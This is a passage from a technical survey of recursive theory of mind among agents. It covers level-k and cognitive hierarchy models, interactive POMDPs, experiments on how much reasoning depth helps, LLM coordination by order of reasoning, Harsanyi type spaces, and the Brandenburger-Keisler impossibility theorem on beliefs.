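The economists Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, in which a level-k agent thinks the other could be at any lower level. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

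f(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!,

where λ is the average level. Ann takes the shares of the levels below her own and rescales them to add up to 1. If λ is 1.5 and she is at level 2, she gives Bob a probability of 0.4 of being at level 0 and 0.6 of being at level 1. He will probably go to the far office, so she goes to the near one, as before. But if λ is 0.5, she gives level 0 a probability of two thirds and goes to the far office. So does everybody else above level 0, because level-0 people then outnumber all the others combined.

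### A goal that depends on depth

Ann's goals can flip in the same way. Suppose Bob wants the door open. Ann will adopt his goal only if she expects him to make an effort, and Bob makes an effort only if he expects no help. At level 0, Ann ignores what Bob wants, and Bob tries to open the door on his own.

| Level | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | doesn't adopt his goal | makes an effort |
| 1 | adopts it | makes an effort |
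| 2 | adopts it | leaves it to her |
| 3 | doesn't adopt it | leaves it to her |
| 4 | doesn't adopt it | makes an effort |

At level 3, Ann reasons that Bob is counting on her and will do nothing, so she doesn't take on his goal. Level 4 is the same as level 0, and the pattern repeats from there.

These two rules form a cycle, so they have no fixed point. If she stops reasoning at a finite depth, she still gets a definite answer, but it depends on the depth. At least one of them must also mispredict the other, since two correct predictions would make a fixed point. For example, if both are at level 2, she takes on his goal expecting him to work at it too, but he sits down. The last order of belief matters as much as the first here, unlike in the models of mutual sympathy.

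### Models that contain models

Ann may not know Bob's level, or what he wants. The Recursive Modeling Method, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee developed in the 1990s, allows for both kinds of uncertainty. As Albrecht and Stone explain, Ann considers several models of Bob, predicts his action under each, and weights the predictions by how probable she thinks each model is. Each model of Bob can contain several models of her, so the models form a tree. At the bottom of the tree, she assumes fixed probabilities, such as equal ones for every action. In the search for the key, she might think there is a 0.7 probability that Bob hasn't noticed her and will go to the near office, and a 0.3 probability that he expects her there and will go to the far one. The far office is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to her, and the near one 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

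Its successor is the interactive POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends a planning model, the MDP, to an agent that isn't sure what state the world is in. The agent assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities after every observation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) replaces the state with an *interactive state*, which combines a state of the physical world with a model of the other agent. A full model of Bob includes his beliefs, what he can do and observe, how his actions change the world, and his rewards. His beliefs can in turn be about models of Ann. Simpler models of Bob only map what he has seen to what he does.

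After each turn, Ann updates her beliefs in three steps:

1. For each model of Bob, she works out what he would have done.
2. She works out how his action and hers would have changed the world, and how likely her own observation would then be.
3. For each thing Bob might have observed, she carries out *his* update and puts his new beliefs into the model.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example has two doors, with a prize worth 10 behind one and a tiger behind the other. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger is again placed at random behind one of the two. The players can also hear each other's doors creak, with 90% accuracy. A player who looks only one turn ahead should open a door only when more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

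Suppose Bob looks one turn ahead and ignores Ann. Both listen twice, and Ann hears a growl from the left each time, which makes her 97% sure that the tiger is there. She doesn't know what Bob heard, but she can work through his reasoning. With probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, his two growls came from the same side, and he will now open a door. Otherwise he is back at 50% and will listen again. Suppose Ann listens a third time. If she hears a creak, Bob has opened a door with probability 0.97, and her first two growls are almost worthless. If she hears silence, he is still listening with probability 0.86, so she can infer that he probably doesn't know where the tiger is.

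The definition assumes that Ann can't observe Bob's beliefs directly and can change them only by changing something he observes. Her rewards, though, may depend on her model of him as well as on the physical world. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that usually only the physical world will matter, but the dependence on her model is the most useful part of the definition for goal adoption. It allows Ann's reward to include a share of whatever reward her model assigns to Bob, so that she starts to pursue what he wants as she learns what it is.

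The computation required grows quickly with depth. If Ann considers M models at each level, a problem of level l requires solving about Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3, and even one is hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) approximates the solutions by random sampling. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the time needed to predict the other agent grows only in proportion to the depth, because the method treats that agent as if it could see the whole state of the world. This works well for agents with good sensors, but it would fail for Bob in the corridor, whose behaviour makes sense only if he doesn't know where the key is.

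### Everybody is one step ahead

In all these models, Ann assumes Bob reasons less deeply than she does. She can't model him as her equal, because modelling a level-2 Bob would, by definition, make her a level-3 agent. So two agents at the same level are both always wrong about each other's level, though they may still predict each other's actions correctly. For example, if Ann and Bob had to meet in the same office instead of splitting up, agents at every level would choose the near one.

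In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) simulated such agents playing each other repeatedly. Their level-0 agent learns how often its opponent makes each choice. Higher-level agents try to work out how the opponent learns, always assuming that it is at a lower level. Every pairing of levels 0 to 4 played 512 rounds of two games, hide-and-seek and a coordination game like Rabin's choice between the opera and the boxing.

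In hide-and-seek, the deeper reasoner won, though by a smaller margin when the gap between the levels was large. When two agents shared a level of 2 or above, each nearly always concluded that the other was one level below, and their predictions were no better than guesses. In the coordination game, pairs of level-0 agents and pairs of level-1 agents failed to coordinate. Two level-2 agents succeeded because one came to believe that its partner was at level 0 and the other that its partner was at level 1. Both beliefs were wrong, but they led the first agent to behave like a level-1 agent and the second like a level-2 agent.

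Some designs stop at the second order without assuming that one agent reasons less deeply than another. *Cognitive Architecture for Mutual Modelling* (Jacq, Johal and colleagues, 2016) proposes one for a robot that children teach to write. The robot keeps one model of the child and another of itself as the child sees it. If it points at an object and the child looks at its hand instead, the robot infers that the child has misunderstood, so it exaggerates the gesture. Jacq and colleagues stop at the second order because higher orders would be hard to compute in real time. They also rejected modelling the child with a copy of the robot's own program, because that copy would contain a model of the robot, and so on forever. Their second-order model is only a list of estimates, such as whether the robot seems to be struggling, so it doesn't assume that the child thinks less deeply than the robot.

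The robot needs second-order reasoning because the lesson relies on goal adoption. Children practise their letters to help the robot improve, and the robot has to fake enough difficulty to keep them practising. By Castelfranchi's definition, a child can adopt the robot's goal of learning to write even if the robot has no such goal.

Another option is to stop the recursion at random, as Oesterheld's simulating program does. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players have a fixed probability of watching a simulation of their own game before they act, and the simulated players may do the same. This is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, so it can support cooperation that a single game can't. No player has to be at a lower level than another, but the players must hand their decisions to agents that can be simulated.

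### How much depth is useful

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites evidence that people can follow at least seven levels of nesting. In games they seem to use far fewer. Albrecht and Stone report that when Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted the cognitive hierarchy to a large body of data on human play, the average level was 1.5. These findings are compatible because the best depth depends on the opponent. Somebody who can reason to level 7 but takes the other players to be at level 0 will play like a level-1 agent. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) point out that once depth is limited, players have to estimate each other's depth to respond well, and they show how to tell from people's choices whether they are doing so.

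In simulations, too, most of the benefit comes from shallow reasoning. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) set agents of different orders against each other in four competitive games. According to Albrecht and Stone, agents in this line of work gained no significant benefit from going beyond level 2 in repeated rock-paper-scissors or in negotiation. In the trading simulations of *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd and colleagues, 2014), first-order theory of mind helped agents make better trades. Second-order agents did better still, because they considered what competing offers others might make, but returns diminished above that order. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) found little benefit from theory of mind in predictable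 settings, where an agent can do well by learning what others usually do.

In *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that learn by trial and error did slightly better at level 1 than at level 0 in a cooperative navigation task. They did worst at level 2. Level 2 agents also generally did worse in three competitive tasks.

Evolution may favour limited depth even when deeper reasoning carries no penalty. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) used the centipede game, as Levine had. Players in this game choose between taking most of a growing pot and passing. Each simulated player has a depth k and a fixed initial belief t about the earliest step at which people take the pot. Suppose Ann has t = 3 and k = 2. She assumes that Bob has k = 1 and expects her to take the pot at step 3. He would therefore take it at step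 2, so she takes it at step 1. Each stage of this reasoning can also be off by one step in either direction. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

Without theory of mind, strong selection leads most players to take the pot at the first step, which people in experiments seldom do. When players can have theory of mind, those who reason about each other spread under a wide range of conditions. In their summary in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a volume of workshop papers, Lenaerts and colleagues report that in the conditions that best fitted human play, a reasoning depth of 2 was the most common and depths above 3 were the rarest. Optimistic players also spread. They initially believed that others would keep passing for longer than they really did, but their reasoning then led them to take the pot earlier than that belief alone would suggest.

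Depth and optimism offset each other here. In the simplest version, without errors, a player with t = 5 and k = 2 behaves exactly like one with t = 3 and k = 0, so the behavioural data do little to show which of them people resemble. Lenaerts and colleagues also chose the error rate and the strength of selection to fit those data. Their second game, in which the pot doesn't grow, is a better test. There the model favours neutral beliefs and little or no reasoning, which also agrees with experiments. A follow-up, *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025), let several ways of reasoning compete, and one that resembles wishful thinking came to dominate.

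Devaine and colleagues' agents, which learn about their opponents, evolved differently. The deepest reasoners took over the population in pure competition, but level-1 and level-2 reasoners ended up sharing it in pure cooperation.

### Matched and mismatched language models

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that extra depth often fails to help because the partners' orders are mismatched. They built agents of order 0, 1 and 2 from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. An agent of order 1 or 2 first predicts its partner's action by simulating an agent one order lower, then chooses its own action. Partners are "aligned" if their orders differ by one.

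In the simplest task, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds and get 5 points each whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice, and each sees only its partner's last choice. In another task, they must pass each other in a narrow grid within 30 steps. In a third, they cook and deliver a soup in a cramped kitchen within 100 steps. Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times and recorded a failed run as taking the maximum number of steps.

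| Orders | Choosing game (points out of 75) | Narrow grid (steps) | Kitchen (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

If both agents have just chosen A, two order-0 agents both switch to B. Two order-1 agents both stay, because each expects the other to switch. Either way they clash again in every later round, which explains the zeros.

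These tasks are nearly symmetrical, and a difference in order is only one way to break the symmetry. Two agents with no theory of mind could also toss coins until their choices differed, then keep those choices. They would fail about once on average and score about 70. With only two options, any odd difference in order should also work, so orders 0 and 3 should do as well as 0 and 1. Mu and colleagues stopped at order 2, so they didn't test this.

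Their remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's order. It simulates partners of all three orders, tracks which one predicts best, and responds to that one's prediction. In the choosing game, it scored between 70 and 75 with every partner of fixed order. When two such agents were paired, they scored 0 if each always used the best predictor, because they kept adjusting in step. They scored 68 if each picked a predictor at random, with better odds for the more accurate ones. In the kitchen, the adaptive agent averaged 48 steps across a mixed set of partners, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order. A conventional reinforcement learning agent with no explicit theory of mind took 49.

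Alignment mattered less when the choosing game had three options and the models' outputs were more random. Two order-0 agents then scored 40.5, and an aligned pair of orders 1 and 2 scored only 46.5. Mu and colleagues made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one reduced the effect of alignment.

### Estimating how deep the other goes

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, build this kind of learning into the cognitive hierarchy. They treat λ, the average level, as unknown. Ann starts with a Gamma distribution over it, a standard choice that makes the update simple. Its two parameters a and b give an initial estimate of a/b. After she has seen Bob play at levels k₁, …, kₘ, her new estimate is

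λ = (a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m).

If a = 3 and b = 2, Ann's estimate starts at 1.5. Suppose Bob searches for a key three times, going to the near office, then the far one, then the near one again. If Ann reads these choices as levels 0, 1 and 0, her estimate falls to 4/5 = 0.8. A level-2 Ann now gives Bob a 56% chance of being at level 0, so she switches from the near office to the far one.

The framework gives up the generality of an interactive POMDP so that an agent can compute its plan. In one version, each level responds only to the level just below, so an agent at level K solves about K planning problems at the start and later only updates its beliefs. In the other version, each level responds to a mixture of all the levels below, so the agent has to solve the problems again whenever its estimate changes. Solving them exactly may be impossible, so Zhu and colleagues use an approximation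 in which Ann plans as though she will know Bob's level for certain after her next move, and therefore has no reason to act just to find it out.

Zhu and colleagues had not yet reported any experiments, and their update assumes that Ann can tell which level Bob has just played. But in the search for the key, searchers at levels 0 and 2 both go to the near office, so Ann could mistake one for the other. If she were at level 3 and interpreted the same three searches as levels 2, 1 and 2, her estimate would rise to 1.6 instead of falling to 0.8.

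The same ambiguity affects what Ann thinks Bob wants. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese. One walks away, and the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Similarly, suppose Bob sits down in front of the locked door. A level-0 Bob who wanted it open would be trying to open it, so he must not want it open. A level-2 Bob may want it open and be counting on Ann to help. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, partly from such cases, that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. The mouse example supports only a weaker claim, because an observer could remove the second mouse and see where the first one goes. Ann could likewise let Bob see her leave the corridor, then check later whether he has got up.

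## Whether a model can contain every belief agents may hold about each other

Level-k reasoners can't treat each other as equals. It seems to take an endless list of beliefs about beliefs to describe two agents who do. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi found a way to describe them without writing out the list.

### Types

Harsanyi gave each player a set of types. A type specifies whatever the other player is unsure about, such as what this player wants, along with a probability distribution over the other player's types. Because each of those types also specifies beliefs, a short table of types can replace the list of beliefs about beliefs.

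Suppose Ann is either willing to help with the door or too busy, and Bob either wants the door open or is only sorting his keys. Each of them then has two types:

| Type | Belief about the other |
|---|---|
| Willing Ann | 0.8 that Bob wants the door open, 0.2 that he is sorting keys |
| Busy Ann | 0.3 that Bob wants the door open, 0.7 that he is sorting keys |
| Bob who wants the door open | 0.6 that Ann is willing, 0.4 that she is busy |
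| Bob who is sorting keys | 0.1 that Ann is willing, 0.9 that she is busy |

The willing Ann's first three orders of belief are:

1. She gives a probability of 0.8 to Bob's wanting the door open.
2. She thinks that with probability 0.8 he puts the chance that she is willing at 0.6, and with probability 0.2 he puts it at 0.1. On average she expects him to put it at 0.5.
3. A Bob who wants the door open thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Ann gives 0.8 to his wanting it, and a 0.4 chance that she gives 0.3, which averages 0.6. For a Bob who is sorting keys, the average is 0.35. The willing Ann weights these by 0.8 and 0.2 and gets 0.55.

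One can continue to any order without adding a row.

The averages leave out how her beliefs are related. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, give an example in which two players choose heads or tails and want to match. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either, and equally likely to expect either from her. She may think he chooses whatever he expects from her, which would be rational, or that he always chooses the opposite, which would not. A second-order belief therefore has to be a joint belief about what Bob will do (or wants) and what he believes.

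Dekel and Siniscalchi also stress that types are only a way of writing down beliefs. The beliefs themselves are real, and one could in principle discover them by offering people bets.

The table's assumptions are strong, though. It includes no type of Ann who is certain that Bob wants the door open, and both types of Bob assume that a willing Ann puts the chance at exactly 0.8. We can add an Ann who is certain, but then Bob needs beliefs about her. That may require new types of Bob, and Ann would then need beliefs about them.

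### A space with room for every type

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that a single space can contain every type a model could need. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a simpler construction in 1993. It starts from the basic facts, which here are what each player wants. A first-order belief is any probability distribution over the facts about the other player. A second-order belief is any distribution over those facts together with the other player's first-order beliefs, and so on.

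Many of the resulting sequences make no sense. If Ann's first-order belief gives 0.8 to Bob's wanting the door open, her second-order belief can't imply 0.5. Brandenburger and Dekel keep only the coherent sequences, where each order agrees with the ones below. They then use a theorem of Kolmogorov's to combine each coherent sequence into a single probability distribution over the basic facts and Bob's *entire* sequence. But a coherent Ann might still believe that Bob is incoherent, so they also require common belief in coherence. Writing T_A and T_B for the sets of types that remain, X_B for what Bob may want, and Δ for "all probability distributions over", they get

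T_A ≅ Δ(X_B × T_B),

and the same with A and B swapped. The sign ≅ means that each member of one side matches exactly one member of the other. Different types therefore have different beliefs, and *every* possible belief about what Bob wants and what type he is belongs to some type of Ann. This is closure, and neither player has to be a step ahead of the other. The space is also universal, in the sense that any other type space of this kind, such as the four-row table, maps into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs.

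The proofs need assumptions about the basic facts. Mertens and Zamir assumed that the facts form a compact space, and Brandenburger and Dekel assumed a complete separable metric space. Roughly, both conditions ensure that no limits are missing. Both hold if there are finitely many facts. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a compact space, for a canonical type space covering populations so large that no individual affects the total.

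An analogy shows the effect of a missing limit. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob has sent more than one message, more than two, more than three, and so on for every number. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but if Bob can only have sent a finite number of messages, there is no number left to which she can assign any probability. Adding the case in which he never stops solves the problem, because she can assign all her probability to it.

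Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet showed in 1999 that something similar can happen to beliefs about beliefs. Without the topological assumptions, Ann's beliefs can be coherent at every finite order even though no probability distribution over Bob's full sequences matches them all, so no type can hold her beliefs. They had already proved that a universal type space exists even in this setting, but it contains only the sequences that some type can have, which may exclude some coherent ones.

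Heifetz and Samet found that no universal space exists when plain knowledge replaces probabilities. Brandenburger and Keisler survey this and several similar results in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*. In the message example, suppose that, for all Ann knows, Bob may have sent any finite number of messages. If she has probabilities, her beliefs about finite numbers determine whether she also thinks he might never stop, because the probability of "at least n messages" approaches the probability of "he never stops" as n grows. If she only sorts cases into possible and impossible, her beliefs about finite numbers don't determine this. So all the finite orders together can leave part of what Ann knows unspecified. Bob may or may not know that part, and the levels continue without end.

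### Goals that depend on the other's type

In the table, each type's goal is fixed. If Ann's goals depend on Bob's and his depend on hers, we can't fully describe either person's goals before the other's. In *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability*, Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2017) deal with this by building a hierarchy of preferences instead of beliefs. Ann's first-order preferences are her choices among options that don't depend on Bob's preferences. Her second-order preferences also cover options that depend on his first-order preferences, such as "open the door if he would pay to have it opened". Higher orders continue in the same way.

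In a 2011 talk, Bergemann and colleagues illustrated this with two detectives. Each has one of two equally likely backgrounds, and neither knows the other's. Acquitting the suspect is worth 1 to both. Convicting is worth 4 to a detective whose colleague has the same background and 0 otherwise, because detectives enjoy convicting more with someone like-minded. Convicting is therefore worth 2 on average to a detective of either background, so first-order preferences are all the same. Second-order preferences can then have no differences to condition on, and the same holds at every higher order. The hierarchy therefore treats the two backgrounds as one type.

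A small asymmetry distinguishes the two backgrounds. Suppose a conviction is worth slightly more than 2 on average to the second detective if he has one background, and slightly less if he has the other. The first detective can now choose differently depending on his colleague's background, and he would pay for a conviction if his colleague is like-minded. His own two backgrounds still have the same first-order preferences, but their second-order preferences differ.

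Bergemann and colleagues prove that two types have different hierarchies exactly when there is a finite game in which they are *guaranteed* to act differently. Types with the same hierarchy may still act differently in some equilibria. Suppose the original detectives each press one of two buttons. If they press the same one, they get a conviction. Otherwise they get no verdict, worth 0. In one equilibrium, detectives with one background press left and those with the other press right. In another, everybody presses left, so an observer can't count on the buttons to reveal the backgrounds.

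The construction assumes that nobody is indifferent between all outcomes. This excludes the conformist and the contrarian, whose only consistent ranking was total indifference.

In *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) define a different canonical space. Their types describe a person's observable characteristics and personality, and preferences can depend on the other person's type. They give a condition under which a collection of such types is equivalent to part of the canonical space. They also use the framework to model reciprocity and to distinguish truly generous people from those who are generous for strategic reasons.

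Bergemann and colleagues point out, in an early draft, that Gul and Pesendorfer's types contain information that theirs lack. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob is kind. Gul and Pesendorfer's description of her includes what she would want if he were unkind. Bergemann and colleagues' preference hierarchy doesn't, because no choice she makes while certain of his kindness could reveal it. This matters for goal adoption because, by Castelfranchi's definition, Ann has adopted Bob's goal only if she would drop it once she believed he no longer had it. If she is certain that he has it, the hierarchy doesn't include whether she would drop it.

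Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis take a more abstract approach in *Universal Preference Spaces for Expected Utility via a Banach-type Functorial Fixed Point* (2025). They start from a rule that turns any suitable space into a space of utility functions over it, and under certain conditions they find a space that the rule leaves unchanged.

### Two reasons to want what Bob wants

Even when behaviour shows that Ann's preferences depend on Bob's, it may not show why. We can adapt an example from the same early draft. Suppose a painting is worth 90 to Ann if it is genuine and 0 if it is a copy, and both are equally likely. She and Bob each form an opinion, which is right two times in three.

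If Ann likes the painting, she thinks it is genuine with probability 2/3 and would pay 60. She also thinks there is a 5/9 chance that Bob likes it. If he does, the painting is genuine with probability 4/5 and is worth 72 to her. If he doesn't, their opinions cancel out and it is worth 45.

A second Ann might not care whether the painting is genuine. She also thinks there is a 5/9 chance that Bob likes it, because their tastes are similar. Owning a painting he likes is worth 72 to her, and owning one he dislikes is worth 45. Although the first Ann treats Bob's opinion as evidence and the second cares about it for its own sake, they make the same choice in every game as long as nobody finds out whether the painting is genuine.

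The two Anns would act differently if an expert could certify the painting. The first would pay 90 for it whatever Bob thought, while the second would still want to know whether he liked it. Similarly, Ann may want the door open because Bob does, or because his wanting it open suggests that there is something worth having in the room. An observer who can't show her the room may be unable to tell which reason she has.

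If the observer sees only what Ann would pay in advance, even the 5/9 is uncertain. Ann would pay the same amounts if she thought Bob equally likely to like or dislike the painting, and valued it at 80 if he likes it and 40 if he doesn't. She would then pay 40 to receive it only if he likes it, 20 to receive it only if he doesn't, and 60 to receive it either way.

### A belief that nobody can have

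Brandenburger and Keisler prove that, in one sense, no model can contain every belief that two agents could have about each other, although the universal type space seems to do so in another sense.

Their models consist of possible states of Ann and possible states of Bob. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible and rules out the rest, and Bob does the same with hers. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state she considers possible. She *assumes* it if she also considers possible every state in which it is true. If the states she considers possible are exactly those in which Bob wants the door open, she assumes that he wants it open. She also believes that he wants the door open or a cup of tea, but she doesn't assume it, because she has ruled out the states in which he wants only tea. What she assumes is therefore her strongest belief, the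 one that implies all the others.

The paradox is that the following can't be true: Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. The contradiction appears when we ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

- Suppose she does. This is just what she thinks Bob assumes, so in her view his assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong.
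- Suppose she doesn't. Then in her view Bob assumes something false, so she does believe that his assumption is wrong.

The formal proof avoids the word "wrong" because it is imprecise. Let D be the statement that none of the Bobs Ann considers possible considers her, as she actually is, possible. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes D. If D is true of her, every Bob she considers possible must consider her possible, because he considers possible *all* the Anns of whom D is true. This contradicts D. If D is false of her, at least one Bob she considers possible considers her possible. But he considers possible *only* Anns of whom D is true, so D must be true of her, which is again a contradiction. The first case needs "all" and the second needs "only", so the argument works for assuming but not for merely believing.

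To state the theorem, we need a language in which the players think about each other. A first-order language can say which states consider which others possible, and can combine such statements with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". A model is *complete* for a language if every statement in it that is true of some state of Bob is one that some state of Ann assumes, and the other way round. The theorem is that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. Each one has a hole, a statement that is true of some state of one player but that no state of the other assumes. In every model, at least one of these statements marks a hole:

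- a statement that is trivially true
- Bob rules nothing out
- Ann believes that Bob rules nothing out
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules nothing out
- D
- Bob assumes D

An earlier and weaker result follows from counting. If Bob has two states, they form three non-empty sets, so Ann needs three states to be able to assume each set. Bob then needs seven states for her three, and she needs 127 for his seven. No finite number of states is enough for both, and a theorem of Cantor's shows that no infinite number is either. However, when there are infinitely many states, most sets of them cannot be described in the language. An ordinary language has only as many statements as there are whole numbers, so counting alone does not rule out a model that is complete for that language, but the paradox does.

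### Ways out

Complete models become possible if the players can say less about each other:

- They may talk only about facts, such as who makes which move, and not about beliefs. With infinitely many states and not too many symbols, a complete model is then easy to build.
- They may use "believes" without "assumes". Brandenburger and Keisler construct models in which, for every statement that is true of some state, some state of the other player believes it.
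- They may keep both but give up "not". The resulting *positive* language still has "and", "or", "every" and "some". When each player has finitely or countably many strategies, some models are complete for it. In these models the players can't express D, although they can express its opposite, that Ann considers possible some Bob who considers her possible.

One can also keep the whole language and let only one player assume everything. Ann can have a state for every set of Bob's states as long as Bob doesn't need one for every set of hers.

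This doesn't contradict Mertens and Zamir, whose space has a type for every probability distribution but not for every statement a player might assume. The natural counterpart of "the states Bob considers possible" is the support of his distribution, which is the smallest closed set (one that contains all its limits) to which he gives probability 1. In a compact metric space, every non-empty closed set is the support of some distribution, so Bob has a type that assumes it. For each state of Ann, he also has a type that is certain of that state. The same holds for Ann, so each player can at least believe any statement that is true of some state of the other. But neither can assume a statement if the set of states where it is true isn't closed. "Bob rules nothing out" is an example, because a sequence of Bobs who rule nothing out can converge to one who rules something out. D must be another,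 because Brandenburger and Keisler's proof shows that there is a hole at D in any model where the players can assume the trivial statement and at least believe the others on the list. Bob can give D probability 1, but he can't consider possible every state of Ann where D is true without also considering possible some borderline state where it is false.

Brandenburger and Keisler work with possibility instead of probability, but they don't think this difference is decisive. Their own positive results depend on topological assumptions, as does the work on universal spaces. They build models for the positive language in which the players can assume every compact set, which is enough because every positive statement describes a compact set.

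### What this means for goals

If a designer wants Ann's goals to respond to anything one could say about Bob's mind, the theorem implies that some of the conditions in her instructions will never be met. For example, she will never act on the instruction "adopt Bob's goal if you believe that he assumes D", however much she learns about him. Her rule can cover every assumption Bob could make only if those assumptions are limited to what some restricted language can express. Game theorists face the same limit, because some of their arguments about what rational players will do require a complete model. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether a single logic could express rationality, have complete models for every game and support those arguments.

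Ann and Bob can still model each other under the theorem, and conditions like "Bob believes that I want the door open" cause no difficulty. The theorem applies even to players with unlimited memory and computing power.

The universal type space also doesn't explain why some pairs of goals are inconsistent. If Ann wants the door open exactly if Bob doesn't want it open, and Bob wants it open exactly if Ann does, their rules contradict each other, and a larger space of types can't fix that. If instead each wants the door open exactly if the other does, the rules allow two possibilities: both want it open, or neither does. The universal space contains both possibilities and every belief Ann and Bob might have about which one holds, but it doesn't select one of them.

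### Players who stop at some depth

Every type in the Mertens–Zamir space has beliefs of every order, which real people don't. Tomasz Strzalecki built a universal space for players who, like level-k reasoners, stop reasoning at some finite depth, and it shares no types with the Mertens–Zamir space. Heifetz and Kets combine the two spaces in *All Types Naive and Canny* (2012). They had in mind people like some participants in guessing games who knew where unlimited reasoning would lead but doubted that everyone else would follow it.

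At every order, their construction divides the belief sequences into those that stop there and those that continue. A player who stops at depth k can have beliefs only about players who stop earlier, but a player who never stops can have beliefs about everybody. She might, for example, assign probability 1/2 to Bob stopping at depth 1, 1/4 to depth 2, 1/8 to depth 3, and so on. Combining the two older spaces would leave her out, because one contains only players who stop, and in the other nobody who reasons without end thinks that anybody else might stop. The Mertens–Zamir space is the part of the new space where it is common belief that everybody reasons without end.

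In this space, Ann can believe that Bob reasons about beliefs as deeply as she does only if her own reasoning has no finite limit. If her reasoning stops at some finite depth, she also can't have common knowledge of anything nontrivial, though she can in Kets's more general framework.

A slight doubt about the other's depth of reasoning can change what players may reasonably do. Heifetz and Kets (2013), in *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté*, use a game that can be pictured as two people, Ann and Bob, at a stuck door. If both push, each gets s. Pushing alone yields s − 1, and not pushing yields 0. If it is common belief that s is ½, pushing is sensible for Ann only if she expects Bob to push.

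Now suppose Ann believes that s is ½, believes that Bob believes it, and so on for a hundred levels, but at the next level the imagined player believes that s is −1. That player certainly won't push. The player one level before expects this, so pushing would be worth −½ to him, and he won't push either. The same reasoning applies at each earlier level, so Ann doesn't push. High-order beliefs hardly mattered in the models of mutual sympathy, but here a single one determines what she does. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that this is typical. If it is common belief that everybody reasons without end, then in a broad class of games almost every type has only one action that survives such reasoning.

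The argument doesn't apply to a player of depth 1. Suppose she thinks s is equally likely to be 2 or −1, which averages ½, and has no beliefs about what Bob believes. She can't rule out his pushing or his not pushing, so either choice is reasonable for her. Then either choice can also be reasonable for a player of depth 2 who thinks he is playing against her, and so on for each greater depth. Heifetz and Kets prove that in typical games of this kind, both choices remain reasonable even for some players who never stop reasoning and who almost commonly believe that the others never stop either. Both choices also remain reasonable if those players' beliefs change slightly.

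## Agents that learn about equally capable agents

A type space can include a true belief about Bob without giving Ann a way to reach it. She has to start with a guess about how he behaves and revise it as she watches him, while he does the same with her. It isn't obvious that this can work when the two are equally capable reasoners.

The difficulty appears even in matching pennies. In each round, Ann and Bob show one side of a coin at the same moment. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann has a program that reads the record of past rounds and always gives a definite prediction of Bob's next move. If Bob has a copy, he can run it on the same record and show the opposite of what it predicts, so the program is wrong in every round. Improving the program doesn't help, because Bob can copy the improved version too. The program also can't simulate Bob to predict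 his move, because the two would simulate each other forever.

A predictor can avoid this problem by giving probabilities. If Bob tosses a fair coin, "heads with probability ½" is a correct prediction and knowing it gives him no advantage, but so far he has no reason to toss a coin.

### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) gives conditions under which players learn about each other. The players repeat the same game forever and see each other's past actions. Each knows her own payoffs and maximises their discounted sum, given her beliefs about the others' strategies. A strategy gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible record of play. The crucial condition is that each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.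 Bayesian updating then leads every player to predict future play accurately, and play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

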